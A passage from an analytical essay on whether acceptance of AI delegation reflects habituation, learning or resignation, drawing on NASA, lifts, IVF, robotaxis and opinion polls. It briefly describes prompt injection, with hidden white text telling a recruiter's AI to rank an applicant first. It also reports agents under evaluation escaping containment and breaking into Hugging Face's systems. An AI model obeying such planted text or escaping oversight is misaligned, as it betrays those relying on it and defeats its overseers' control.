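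These engineers still noticed the erosion, and some still objected, so they had not habituated in the psychologists' sense. But the organization had come to interpret the damage differently. Surveying NASA's staff on whether they had noticed the erosion would not have revealed this change.

A clean record is some evidence of safety, though often weak, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 79% of the time, compared with about 38% if the chance was 1 in 25. The record therefore favoured the lower risk by only about two to one, and it was even weaker evidence about a launch in colder weather than any before. A good record with last year's AI agent has the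 same weakness if this year's agent can do more.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in a 2025 essay. One of his concerns is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, an applicant could add white text to a white page telling the recruiter's system to rank them first. According to daily.dev's summary of the essay, organizations mistake an absence of successful attacks for robust security and bypass protections such as human oversight, even though vendors acknowledge the weaknesses. Willison (2025), who recommended the essay on his blog, wondered whether anyone would care before an attack did enough economic damage to make headlines.

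Agents have since caused serious incidents of other kinds. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barkett and colleagues cite this incident in arguing that AI companies are drifting as NASA did. They point to pressure to release products quickly and to safety findings that may not reach the people who decide on a release. They also object that the companies write and enforce many of their own safety policies.

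They compare this with Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on behalf of the regulator. The aircraft's software for pushing its nose down began as a minor system for rare situations, but during development Boeing gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Assessors found each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then led the software to push down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after the pilots failed to override it. The software's powers had grown in much the same way as those of the recruiter's system.

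Barkett and colleagues chose organizations that had suffered disasters, so their cases can't show how often this kind of drift ends in one. Many organizations relax a rule because experience has shown it to be stricter than necessary. To distinguish such learning from drift, the researchers suggest comparing successive versions of AI companies' safety policies. Revisions that follow new information about safety would indicate learning, while revisions that follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and make the wording more permissive would indicate drift. The researchers have not yet run this test, and they accept that the evidence so far fits both explanations.

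### Why good results would leave nothing to complain about

If delegation turned out well and people could reverse it whenever they liked, someone who cares only about consequences would say that it harmed no one. The applicants get fair treatment, the company gets good staff, and the recruiter could go back to reading applications next week. If habituation makes people slow to notice errors or unable to do the work themselves, those effects already count as harms on this view. But no one would have reason to object to habituation apart from its effects, so it would not count as a further harm.

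People who hold this view can also explain why the surgeon should have asked before removing the healthy appendix. Surgeons who don't ask will eventually remove something a patient wanted to keep, so patients are safer if every surgeon has to ask. Likewise, they can say that a town that loses its ballots in a flood should vote again because in real life nobody can be sure who would have won. These explanations are plausible, but they apply less well when everyone can see that an unchosen change has had good results.

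People who focus on results also disagree about whether losing influence is itself a bad result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the philosopher Adam Bales's three forms of disempowerment, in which AI systems exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Davidson would not object to the third if the systems decided well. Someone who would object even then comes close to the view that losing one's say is a harm in its own right. The paper itself argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

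### What to measure and when to stop worrying

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy's output comes from AI, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. They also propose tracking whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. None of these measures covers people's attitudes toward AI. Someone who regards unchosen habituation as a harm would begin with those attitudes and ask whether objections faded regardless of how well AI systems worked, and whether anyone with the authority to decide on the systems' use ever did so.

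Measuring results company by company can miss harms that appear only when many companies delegate to the same system. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn of a "monoculture of advice" in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant who tries all five has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five use the same system and it makes the same errors each time, the chance is 1 in 5. Each employer's error rate is still 20%, so none would find the problem in its own records.

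Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not think delegation is necessarily harmful, since AI advice can help people who have no access to a professional. They caution that most studies measure what people intend or report, and seldom whether they actually rely on AI in consequential decisions.

Reversibility needs a separate check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives and rules. The recruiter's company could find out whether it has kept that ability by switching the system off for a week each year and hiring by hand.

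If the staff managed this well and a check on rejected applicants found no unfairness, people who care only about results could stop worrying, even though nobody had ever discussed the Friday report. Those who think unchosen habituation is a harm would still want the discussion. If the board instead debated the matter thoroughly and then voted to dismiss everyone who knew how to hire, that would answer the objection about unchosen habituation, but people who care about results would have much more reason to worry.

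## The view that growing acceptance is mostly learning

Parents who hire a new babysitter might leave her with their toddler for an hour, then for an evening, and a year later for a whole weekend. They would have refused the weekend if she had proposed it at the interview. Few people would call this change habituation, because the parents have since seen how she copes. Refusing at the interview and agreeing a year later would both be sensible.

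People who think acceptance of AI is mostly learning see the recruiter's company in the same way. On the first day nobody there knew whether the software could choose applicants, so they had good reason to turn down the Friday report. Four years later they know much more. People who accept in steps what they would have refused all at once may only have been waiting for evidence.

The effects of exposure and evidence are hard to separate because each week with the system usually makes it more familiar and also gives people another chance to see how well it works. As with the manager who stopped objecting to automatic rejections, the way to tell them apart is to ask whether people would have kept objecting if the system had worked badly. Two older technologies, lifts without operators and in vitro fertilization, give some idea of the answer.

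### Lifts without operators

In 1857 the Haughwout department store in New York installed a passenger lift with a brake to catch the car if its rope snapped. According to Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), customers refused to use it and the store took it out. Hotel guests with luggage were more willing to ride, and lifts gradually became ordinary, though an operator drove each one.

Removing the lift operator frightened people again. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) reports that when automatic lifts appeared around 1900, passengers who found no operator inside walked straight back out. A strike by New York's operators in 1945 kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, and building owners demanded a change. Manufacturers advertised automatic lifts with pictures of children pressing the buttons. According to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*,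 Westinghouse introduced one in 1954 that gave passengers recorded instructions. The New Yorker reported that the public was still wary, and that owners would keep operators in the new automatic cars until tenants were brave enough to ride without them.

Tenants soon accepted lifts without operators. New York had 35,000 lift operators in 1950 and 10,000 by November 1963, according to *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, a news item from that month on the website Realtime1960s.

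Much of the fifty-year delay in accepting operatorless lifts had a technical cause, even though it looks like the time people needed to lose their fear. Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* explains that early automatic lifts answered one call at a time, stopped level with the floor only at low speeds and left passengers to work the doors. In 1925 engineers at Otis finished a system that could collect several passengers on one trip, but passengers still had to open and close the doors, and busy buildings typically kept their operators. Stephen Nichols, an Otis engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, presumably meaning the first fully automatic one. Owners of busy buildings therefore had a good reason to employ operators for most of those fifty years, and acceptance grew quickly once lifts could do the operators'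 job.

People learned that automatic lifts were safe mostly from the absence of bad news about other passengers. They could not have learned it just from their own rides. Suppose an office worker takes ten rides a day for 250 days a year, and each ride has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her. She has a 78% chance of surviving the year, so a safe year would be only weak evidence that lifts were safe. But lifts that dangerous would kill more than a fifth of regular passengers annually, and everyone would hear about it. Newspapers had printed lurid accounts of lift deaths in the nineteenth century, so they would hardly have ignored repeated deaths in automatic lifts.

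People also stopped noticing lifts. The American Historical Association's *Elevator Sounds* suggests that as passengers came to trust lifts, they had less need to listen closely to the machinery. If so, their inattention was reasonable because it came from learning.

Lift operators had been witnesses as well as drivers, and it is less clear that people learned anything about the loss of a witness. In 1963 some young women in New York would not enter an empty automatic lift and waited until half a dozen people were on board. No police figures showed that crime had risen, and some newer buildings installed cameras. Few passengers worry about the missing operator today, but it is hard to know whether they found out that the risk was small or just stopped thinking about it.

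Dickinson includes lifts, along with novels and comic books, in a long list of inventions that people feared too much. He concludes that AI rarely needs new laws, because general rules such as the duty to take reasonable care already cover most of the harm it could do. But he also describes the many laws that legislatures passed on lifts, which covered details such as the strength of the ropes and the brakes. *Elevator Sounds* lists regulation among the reasons people came to trust lifts. The fear that now looks excessive may therefore have helped make lifts safe.

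### In vitro fertilization

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born in England on 25 July 1978. Commentators often use the public's reaction as an example of how fast people get over their fear of a new technology. According to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, a 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults between 4 and 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth. Kiefer (2003) reports in *Gallup Brain* that 93% had heard of the baby, 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. 53% said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child.

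The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that there was no turnaround because the public approved of IVF from the start. The two polls cannot settle this because their questions differed. Harris asked about God's will, while Gallup gave people a reason on each side, that IVF was "not natural" or that it would help couples who could not have children. Some people might have agreed with Harris's statement and still wanted to help those couples.

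If opinion did change, it probably changed too quickly for habituation to be the main cause. IVF had produced one baby, and the public had known about her for two weeks. The obvious explanation is that people had feared IVF partly because they didn't know what would happen, and then they saw that the baby was healthy.

One healthy baby was weak evidence about safety, though. If IVF had caused serious abnormalities in one baby out of ten, the first would still have had a 90% chance of being healthy. The evidence was also selective. *A Baby Named Louise*, a history of the ethics of the case, says that her parents had to agree to a test during pregnancy and to an abortion if it showed an abnormality, so a pregnancy with a detected abnormality would not have led to a birth for newspapers to report. *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, a study of the British press, finds that reporters covered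 the birth as a happy family story rather than a science story. So people learned that IVF could work, and many approved of it before they could have known how often it went wrong.

Better evidence came later, with more than a million IVF babies born by 2003. In repeated Australian polls, support for using IVF to help infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. Either learning about IVF or getting used to it would explain that rise.

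A Gallup poll from May 2024 seems to support the learning view. *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but that they split 49% to 43% on whether it is moral to destroy leftover frozen embryos. Seeing healthy children born through IVF can ease worries about safety, but it can't settle the moral status of an embryo. If 46 years of exposure had dulled people's objections to IVF in general, it should have dulled this one too. However, people meet these children all the time and almost never see a clinic discard an embryo, so they have had much less chance to get used to the destruction of embryos.

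A lift that falls makes the news, and parents know if their child is ill. But nobody follows up the applicants whom the recruiter's software rejects, so the company could hear no bad news for years, however badly the system performed.

### Slow adoption as a safeguard

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society much as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns the methods into products, and from adoption, when people and firms decide to use the products. The speed of each is limited, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They expect people to stay in control during that time and to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI.

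If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have time to adapt, and moving in small steps is a safeguard. Suppose the recruiter's system rejects fifty applicants in its first month, and someone who reads all fifty applications notices that it has turned down everyone who took time off to care for a relative. The vendor corrects this before the system handles five thousand. A company that bought the final arrangement on the first day would have made the same mistake on a far larger scale, with nobody in a position to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, and they prefer policies that make society resilient.

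Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow change most likely but not certain, and some change has been fast. Programmers, for example, came to rely on coding agents within a couple of years. However, Narayanan and Kapoor treat highly consequential tasks separately from others, and many programming mistakes are easy to undo.

But a company doesn't learn by going slowly unless someone reads the fifty applications. A company that took ten years over the same steps and never looked at a rejected applicant would know no more at the end, and the slow pace would make the change harder to see. A good record is also weaker evidence about software that the vendor keeps replacing than about a lift, which did the same job in 1965 as in 1955.

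### What resistance can cost

If fear outlasts the evidence, people can also accept a technology too slowly. Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that this is happening with driverless cars. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at the dark junctions to wait for instructions, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Waymo's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash or an injury, while on an average day about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers.

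Waymo reports that its cars have driven more than 220 million miles with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. Slotkin adds that peer-reviewed analyses reached similar conclusions. About 115 people die on American roads each day, or about 42,000 a year. If replacing human drivers prevented only half of those deaths, each year of delay would eventually lead to about 21,000 more deaths.

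This is a strong argument against treating resistance as the safe choice, but the evidence covers only one company's cars in the places where they operate. The evidence is also much stronger for injuries than for deaths. Americans average only about three deaths per 220 million miles driven, too few for a precise comparison.

Slotkin's argument also counts against the view that people mostly learn. He complains that strong safety data has not brought much more public trust, and he attributes this to drivers overrating their own skill when they compare themselves with the machine. People who give too little weight to favourable evidence about an unfamiliar technology may also give too little weight to unfavourable evidence once they are used to it. Waymo's *Examples of automation that raised eyebrows before becoming mainstream* begins its list with lifts, and describes people in Phoenix as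 used to seeing the company's cars. Some of those people have ridden in the cars and can judge them a little, but others have only seen them go past.

### The reversal test

People may also resist a change just because it is a change. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One study it cites asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers who already had the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

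The reversal test is meant to detect this bias:

1. Someone objects that raising a certain quantity would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would make things better.
3. If they think that would be worse too, they are claiming that the present level is better than those on either side of it. Few levels are, so they owe an explanation of why this one is.
4. If they have no good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

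Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people think it would be bad to raise everyone's intelligence, but hardly anyone wants to lower it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the current level were already the best one.

Suppose the recruiter's system rejects 40% of applications without anyone reading them, and the vendor offers to raise this to 60%. A manager objects, but she doesn't want to cut the figure to 20% either. She may have a good reason, perhaps that the bottom 40% lack a licence the job requires and the next 20% are borderline. She could also argue that changing the process would cost more than it saved, or that the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord allow that such answers can succeed. But if she can say only that 40% feels about right, she may just be attached to the current setting. A colleague who thinks 40%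 is already too high passes the test, because attachment to the current setting can't explain that objection.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test. Suppose many applicants start sending scanned documents that the software cannot read, so the share it rejects falls to 20%. To restore the usual 40%, the manager lets the software reject some of the close calls. A year later, an update lets it read scans, and the share is about to rise to 60%. If she would not take back the close calls, that suggests 60% would have been a good level in the first place.

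The problem is that a year passes between the two changes. Bostrom and Ord consider whether people might have "got used to" the earlier change by then, but they think the effect would be too small to matter. That may be right for their example, in which a treatment offsets brain damage from poisoned water, but someone investigating habituation can't assume the effect is small. The manager may leave the close calls to the software because she has checked its choices, or because the arrangement seems normal after a year.

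The simple test can also count against people who have accepted a change. Suppose the company does move to 60%, and a year later the manager opposes both going on to 80% and going back to 40%. She thought 40% was best when the company was at 40%, and now she thinks 60% is best, rather like the electricity customers. The test gives reason to suspect both judgements, but it can't show which is wrong. It also doesn't address how the company got to 60%. Bostrom and Ord mostly set aside the idea that how a situation came about can make it worse, but people who object to unchosen habituation rely on that idea.

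Only something the manager found out during the year would clear her of bias. If she had someone read a sample of the rejected applications and they were weak, she can show the sample to a colleague who has never used the system. But if she has only stopped feeling uneasy, she has no better case for 60% than she had for 40%.

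## The view that people are resigned rather than accustomed, and what polls show

A woman applying for a job at a company has to upload her CV to its screening software. She thinks a person should read it, and she thought the same last year. But the other firms hiring in her town use similar software, so refusing would only mean not applying. She uploads it, and the company records her as an applicant who went along with automated screening.

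People who hold the resignation view think that much of the apparent acceptance of AI is resignation. When an employer makes its staff use an AI assistant, or a bank closes a branch and leaves its customers with a chatbot, people use AI more but think no better of it. If so, neither habituation nor learning explains their behavior, because both are accounts of why people stop objecting, and these people still object.

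Polls can test whether people are resigned to AI or accustomed to it. A resigned person who answers honestly will keep objecting, since she loses nothing by telling a pollster what she thinks. So if most people are resigned, their objections should hold steady as their use of AI grows, whereas habituation should weaken those objections, at least where people often encounter AI.

### Digital resignation

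The idea of resignation comes from research on privacy. Many people say they care about privacy but click "accept" whenever a website asks for their data. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) explains this as digital resignation, the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. It argues that this resignation is a rational response to consumer surveillance. Others commonly conclude that these people don't really care about privacy, or that they consider their data a fair exchange for free services.

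Suppose it takes ten minutes to opt out of one company's data collection, and 200 companies hold data about you. Opting out of all of them would take about 33 hours, and any company you missed could still sell your data to the others. You could care a great deal about privacy and sensibly decide not to start.

In a 2015 telephone survey, Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy asked 1,506 American internet users whether they agreed with two statements: that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and that they had come to accept having little control over it. The researchers classed the 58% who agreed with both as resigned.

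This measure is imperfect. People may agree that they have little control because it is true, and it is easy to say you want control when nobody asks what you would give up for it. How people act when refusing becomes easy is better evidence. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people who saw the request refused, although apps had been tracking them for years. Some of them may not have known about the tracking until then, so their refusals may not be evidence of earlier resignation.

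In *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues surveyed another 2,014 adults in autumn 2022. They argue that people can genuinely consent only if they know what companies do with their data and believe they can do something about it. By this standard, the job applicant has not consented to automated screening even if she ticked a box, because she doesn't believe refusing would get her a human reader.

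Draper and Turow also argue that routine corporate practices encourage the sense of helplessness. In an interview with the University of Sydney, Draper said that feeling powerless can discourage people from acting, both alone and together. Resignation may therefore sustain itself. If each applicant assumes complaining is useless, the company receives no complaints and has no reason to offer an alternative.

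### Concern about AI in general

The most useful American poll series, from Pew Research Center (2026), asks adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples of what they do. The latest wave had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

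| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, while use has grown quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in February 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly in the last wave. About a quarter of adults now use some chatbot every day. If exposure alone wore down people's concern about AI, concern should have fallen over these three years.

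However, what people were judging also changed. In 2023 "the increased use of AI" mostly meant chatbots that answered questions, and by 2026 it included agents that work for hours on their own. Someone who worried in 2023 that students would get chatbots to write their essays might no longer think about that in 2026 but worry just as much about agents. He would give Pew the same answer both times, although he had got used to what worried him before. Flat poll results are therefore compatible with habituation if people judge each new use of AI against what they have already accepted. To rule this out, Pew would have to ask every year about one fixed use of AI, such as software that rejects job applicants without a person reading their CVs.

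The steady total also combines opposite trends among younger and older people. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Younger adults use chatbots more, so concern has risen in the group where habituation should be easiest to find. They may be reacting to the job market, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. The fall among the older group could be habituation, but it could equally be relief that the changes they feared in 2023 had not reached them.

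Lasting concern alone doesn't show that people are resigned, because resignation also involves feeling unable to refuse. About half of American adults still don't use chatbots, so many people evidently can refuse. Many users also seem to like them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of all adults think chatbots help their productivity and 5% think they hurt it. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, about six in ten users think chatbots help their productivity.

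Someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still worry about what AI will do to the country. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to affect society badly over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected it to affect them personally in a bad way. A happy user with these worries is less like the job applicant than like the travellers to Ithaca, who lost their railway through sensible individual choices.

People's distrust of the institutions that could act for them is a better sign of resignation. Pew found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten lack confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. A person who thinks AI is advancing too quickly, as 63% do, and who trusts neither the government nor the companies to slow it down has some reason to feel powerless. But Pew did not ask whether people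 had given up trying.

### Robots and AI in Europe

Europeans' opinions of robots worsened while news about robots became much more common. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analyzed answers from 80,396 people in 27 EU countries to Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, in 2012, 2014 or 2017. Interviewers described a robot as a machine that can help people with everyday tasks without constant guidance, for example as a co-worker on a factory floor. They then asked people for their general view of robots, and whether they agreed that robots help people and are necessary for jobs that are too hard or dangerous.

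Gnambs and Appel combined these three answers into a score from 0 to 9. The average fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017. The total fall was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Studies that deliberately try to change people's attitudes typically shift them by about the same amount.

Attitudes changed differently depending on the task. On another scale from 0 to 9, people's comfort with having a robot assist them at work fell from 5.09 to 4.17, almost entirely after 2014. Comfort with surgery by a robot rose from 2.90 to 3.19, and comfort with travelling in a driverless car rose from 2.71 to 2.87 between 2014 and 2017. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news stories about robots taking jobs may explain the fall at work, though they cannot test this with their data. They also describe a theory that would predict the fall, in which people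 think mostly about a technology's benefits when it is far off and give its drawbacks more weight as it comes closer.

If that theory is right, opinion could get worse as a technology approaches and then improve once people have it. Most Europeans in 2017 had heard a lot about robots but had not worked beside one, so the results are weak evidence about habituation to the robots themselves. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) reports that people with more personal experience of robots thought better of them, and that such experience was becoming more common even as overall approval fell.

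Overall approval of robots can fall even as more people gain experience with them and those with experience approve of them more than others do. Suppose that 90% of people with experience of robots approve of them, compared with 68% of everyone else. If the share with experience grows from 10% to 15% and nothing else changes, overall approval rises from about 70% to 71%. If approval falls to 64% instead, at least one of the two groups must have come to like robots less. Something was therefore turning people against robots, and its effect outweighed any benefit from greater experience.

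Most Europeans still viewed robots and AI at work positively in 2024. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), based on 26,415 interviews in April and May 2024, found that 62% viewed them positively, one point more than in the earlier survey it used for comparison, and 32% negatively, two points more. The share who thought AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they create had fallen by eight points since 2017, to 66%. But over the same seven years, the share who thought new digital technologies in general have a positive effect on the economy fell by 13 points, and the share who thought they benefit society fell by eight.

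The same survey gives the clearest evidence that people object to particular delegated decisions. In it, 57% of respondents viewed using digital technologies to select job applicants negatively, and 78% viewed using them to fire workers automatically negatively. Of people with a current or past job, 18% said these technologies had helped hire workers where they worked. Fewer than half of current workers said their employer had told them about such uses. Resignation fits these answers well, because an employee or applicant who dislikes automated management can rarely opt out of it. But workers who were never told may not be resigned, because they may not know there is anything to refuse.

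### Fear of self-driving cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organization, has repeatedly asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. These are the shares who said they would be:

| 2016 | Early 2017 | Late 2017 | Spring 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 78% | 63% | 73% | 71% | 55% | 68% | 66% | 61% |

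Fear was lower in 2025 than in 2016, but it did not decline steadily. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reports a ten-point jump in the spring 2018 survey, after an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* describes a 13-point rise in 2023, which is harder to link to a single event.

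Smaller changes may be noise. FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) describes the latest fall, from 66% to 61%, as a slight improvement. But the 2025 survey had a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, and if the 2024 survey was about as large, a difference of less than six points could easily be due to chance. Less fear also doesn't always mean more trust. In 2022, 55% were afraid, 15% would trust the car, and the other 30% were in neither group.

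People can expect a technology to arrive without wanting it, and that expectation is an important part of resignation. In AAA's 2019 survey, 55% believed that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, but only 19% would have been comfortable putting family members in a self-driving car (Insurance Journal, 2019). YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which Americans' impression of Waymo got worse while more of them considered using it. People may be overcoming their dislike because the service is useful or hard to avoid. Alternatively, some people may have come to dislike Waymo while others, who liked it all along, have found that it now operates in their city.

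### Systems people have used

Most of these polls are about technology that respondents have never tried. In *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults. Of the people who had already taken such a ride, 40% felt extremely or very comfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car. Only 5% of the others did.

Riding in driverless cars may make people more comfortable with them, but the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders could exist even if no ride ever changed anyone's mind. Out of every 100 adults, about five have ridden in a driverless car, and two of those five are comfortable with the cars. About seven of the 100 are comfortable altogether, so two of the seven comfortable people have ridden in one, compared with three of the other 93. If people who were comfortable from the start were about nine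 times as likely to ride, that alone would produce the gap. Both effects probably play a part, since frightened people avoid robotaxis and some passengers relax once they are moving.

In annual surveys of American drivers from 2019 to 2025, trust in "Level 2" systems rose and concerns about them fell (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026). In these systems, which many drivers could try themselves, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise. Over the same years, drivers grew more comfortable with fully automated trains but less comfortable with robotaxis and fully automated private cars. If people were getting used to AI in general, their comfort with driverless cars should have risen too.

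The largest change in opinion comes from San Francisco, where driverless taxis became a common sight. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares two polls that asked voters whether they supported "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads". Support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, when GrowSF polled 802 voters. Opposition fell from 51% to 29%, and strong opposition from 35% to 16%. GrowSF is an advocacy group that favours robotaxis, though it used the same question both times.

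Opposition to the cars fell by 22 points in less than two years, and resignation can't easily explain the drop. A resigned voter might stop writing to the city about the cars, but she would still oppose them when asked. The poll question was about what the city should allow, so voters could answer yes without wanting a ride themselves.

It is harder to tell whether they learned or habituated. When GrowSF asked supporters for their reasons, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers and another 16% said they were safer than ride-hailing services. Learners would give these reasons, but so might people who got used to the cars first and found reasons later. GrowSF lists both growing familiarity and a proven record as likely causes. Another 12% of supporters called the cars the way of the future, which could express enthusiasm or resignation.

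GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes some of the earlier scepticism to incidents involving Cruise, a rival company. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up the robotaxi business. Voters in 2025 were therefore judging a different fleet, and some may have changed their answer because the company they distrusted was gone.

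In a poll of 1,077 registered voters that the San Francisco Chronicle published in 2026 and Mass Transit reprinted, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. The results aren't directly comparable with the two waves of GrowSF's poll because this one offered a middle answer. The poll suggests that opposition stayed limited after the power cut of December 2025. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled during the power cut and at least 63 had to wait for someone to retrieve them.

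Elsewhere the pattern is less clear. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, reports that people in cities where Waymo operates are more likely to accept autonomous vehicles than people in other cities. But Waymo chose those cities and had good reason to start where people like new technology, so residents may have been more accepting before the cars arrived. Waymo also operates in Los Angeles, where most county residents are still sceptical of the cars' safety. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that just 5% had recently used a driverless taxi service, and seeing the cars on the road has evidently not persuaded all of the others.

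### Familiarity and earlier delegation

Gradual delegation could raise acceptance even if nobody forgot their objections, because people who have handed over one task may find it easier to hand over the next. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adopting AI* by surveying 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. They measured support for autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence on a scale from 1 to 4.

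In the 2020 survey, the researchers compared people who had used ride-hailing apps before the pandemic with people who never had. They expected ride-hailing customers to be more willing to let software drive, because these customers had already let someone else drive. Of the 564 people who had never used the apps, 42% supported autonomous vehicles, compared with 62% to 67% of those who had, however often they rode. The difference remained substantial after the researchers allowed for age, education, place of residence and other characteristics.

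The delegation theory did less well in other tests. People without a driving licence, who must also rely on others to drive, supported autonomous vehicles slightly more than people with one, but there were only 123 of them, so the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers also expected more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous cars, because patients already rely on someone else to operate, but they did not find it. They suggest that surgery is a different kind of delegation because patients can't take back control halfway through.

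The researchers also measured familiarity with AI, giving people points for using it at home or at work, recognizing that they used recommendation algorithms, and correctly answering questions about machine learning. Among people who scored high, support was about 9% higher for autonomous vehicles and 10% higher for surgery than among people who scored low, but it did not differ significantly for autonomous weapons. People who used AI supported it more, but answering the machine learning questions correctly was associated with almost no additional support.

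Use seems to matter and knowledge does not, but this may not count against the learning view. The researchers suspect that their questions were too hard, and the questions also tested the wrong knowledge for this purpose. You can learn that your car's lane-keeping system works well on motorways and badly in snow without being able to define machine learning, and that knowledge should affect how far you rely on the system.

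Support for most of the systems fell a little between 2018 and 2020. On the four-point scale, it fell from 2.48 to 2.37 for surgery, from 2.20 to 2.03 for weapons and from 2.57 to 2.36 for cyber defence. The slight rise for vehicles was not statistically significant. Although the people most familiar with AI at a given time were the most favourable, two more years of AI in the news did not increase public support. The European surveys from 2012 to 2014 showed the same pattern.

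### Whether the incidents of 2026 revived people's objections

If people had got used to AI agents, a shocking event should have brought back some of their objections, at least for a while. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July was plausibly such an event. Pew's latest survey ended on June 28, a few weeks before the break-in became an issue, so it can serve as a baseline for measuring any reaction but can't show whether there was one.

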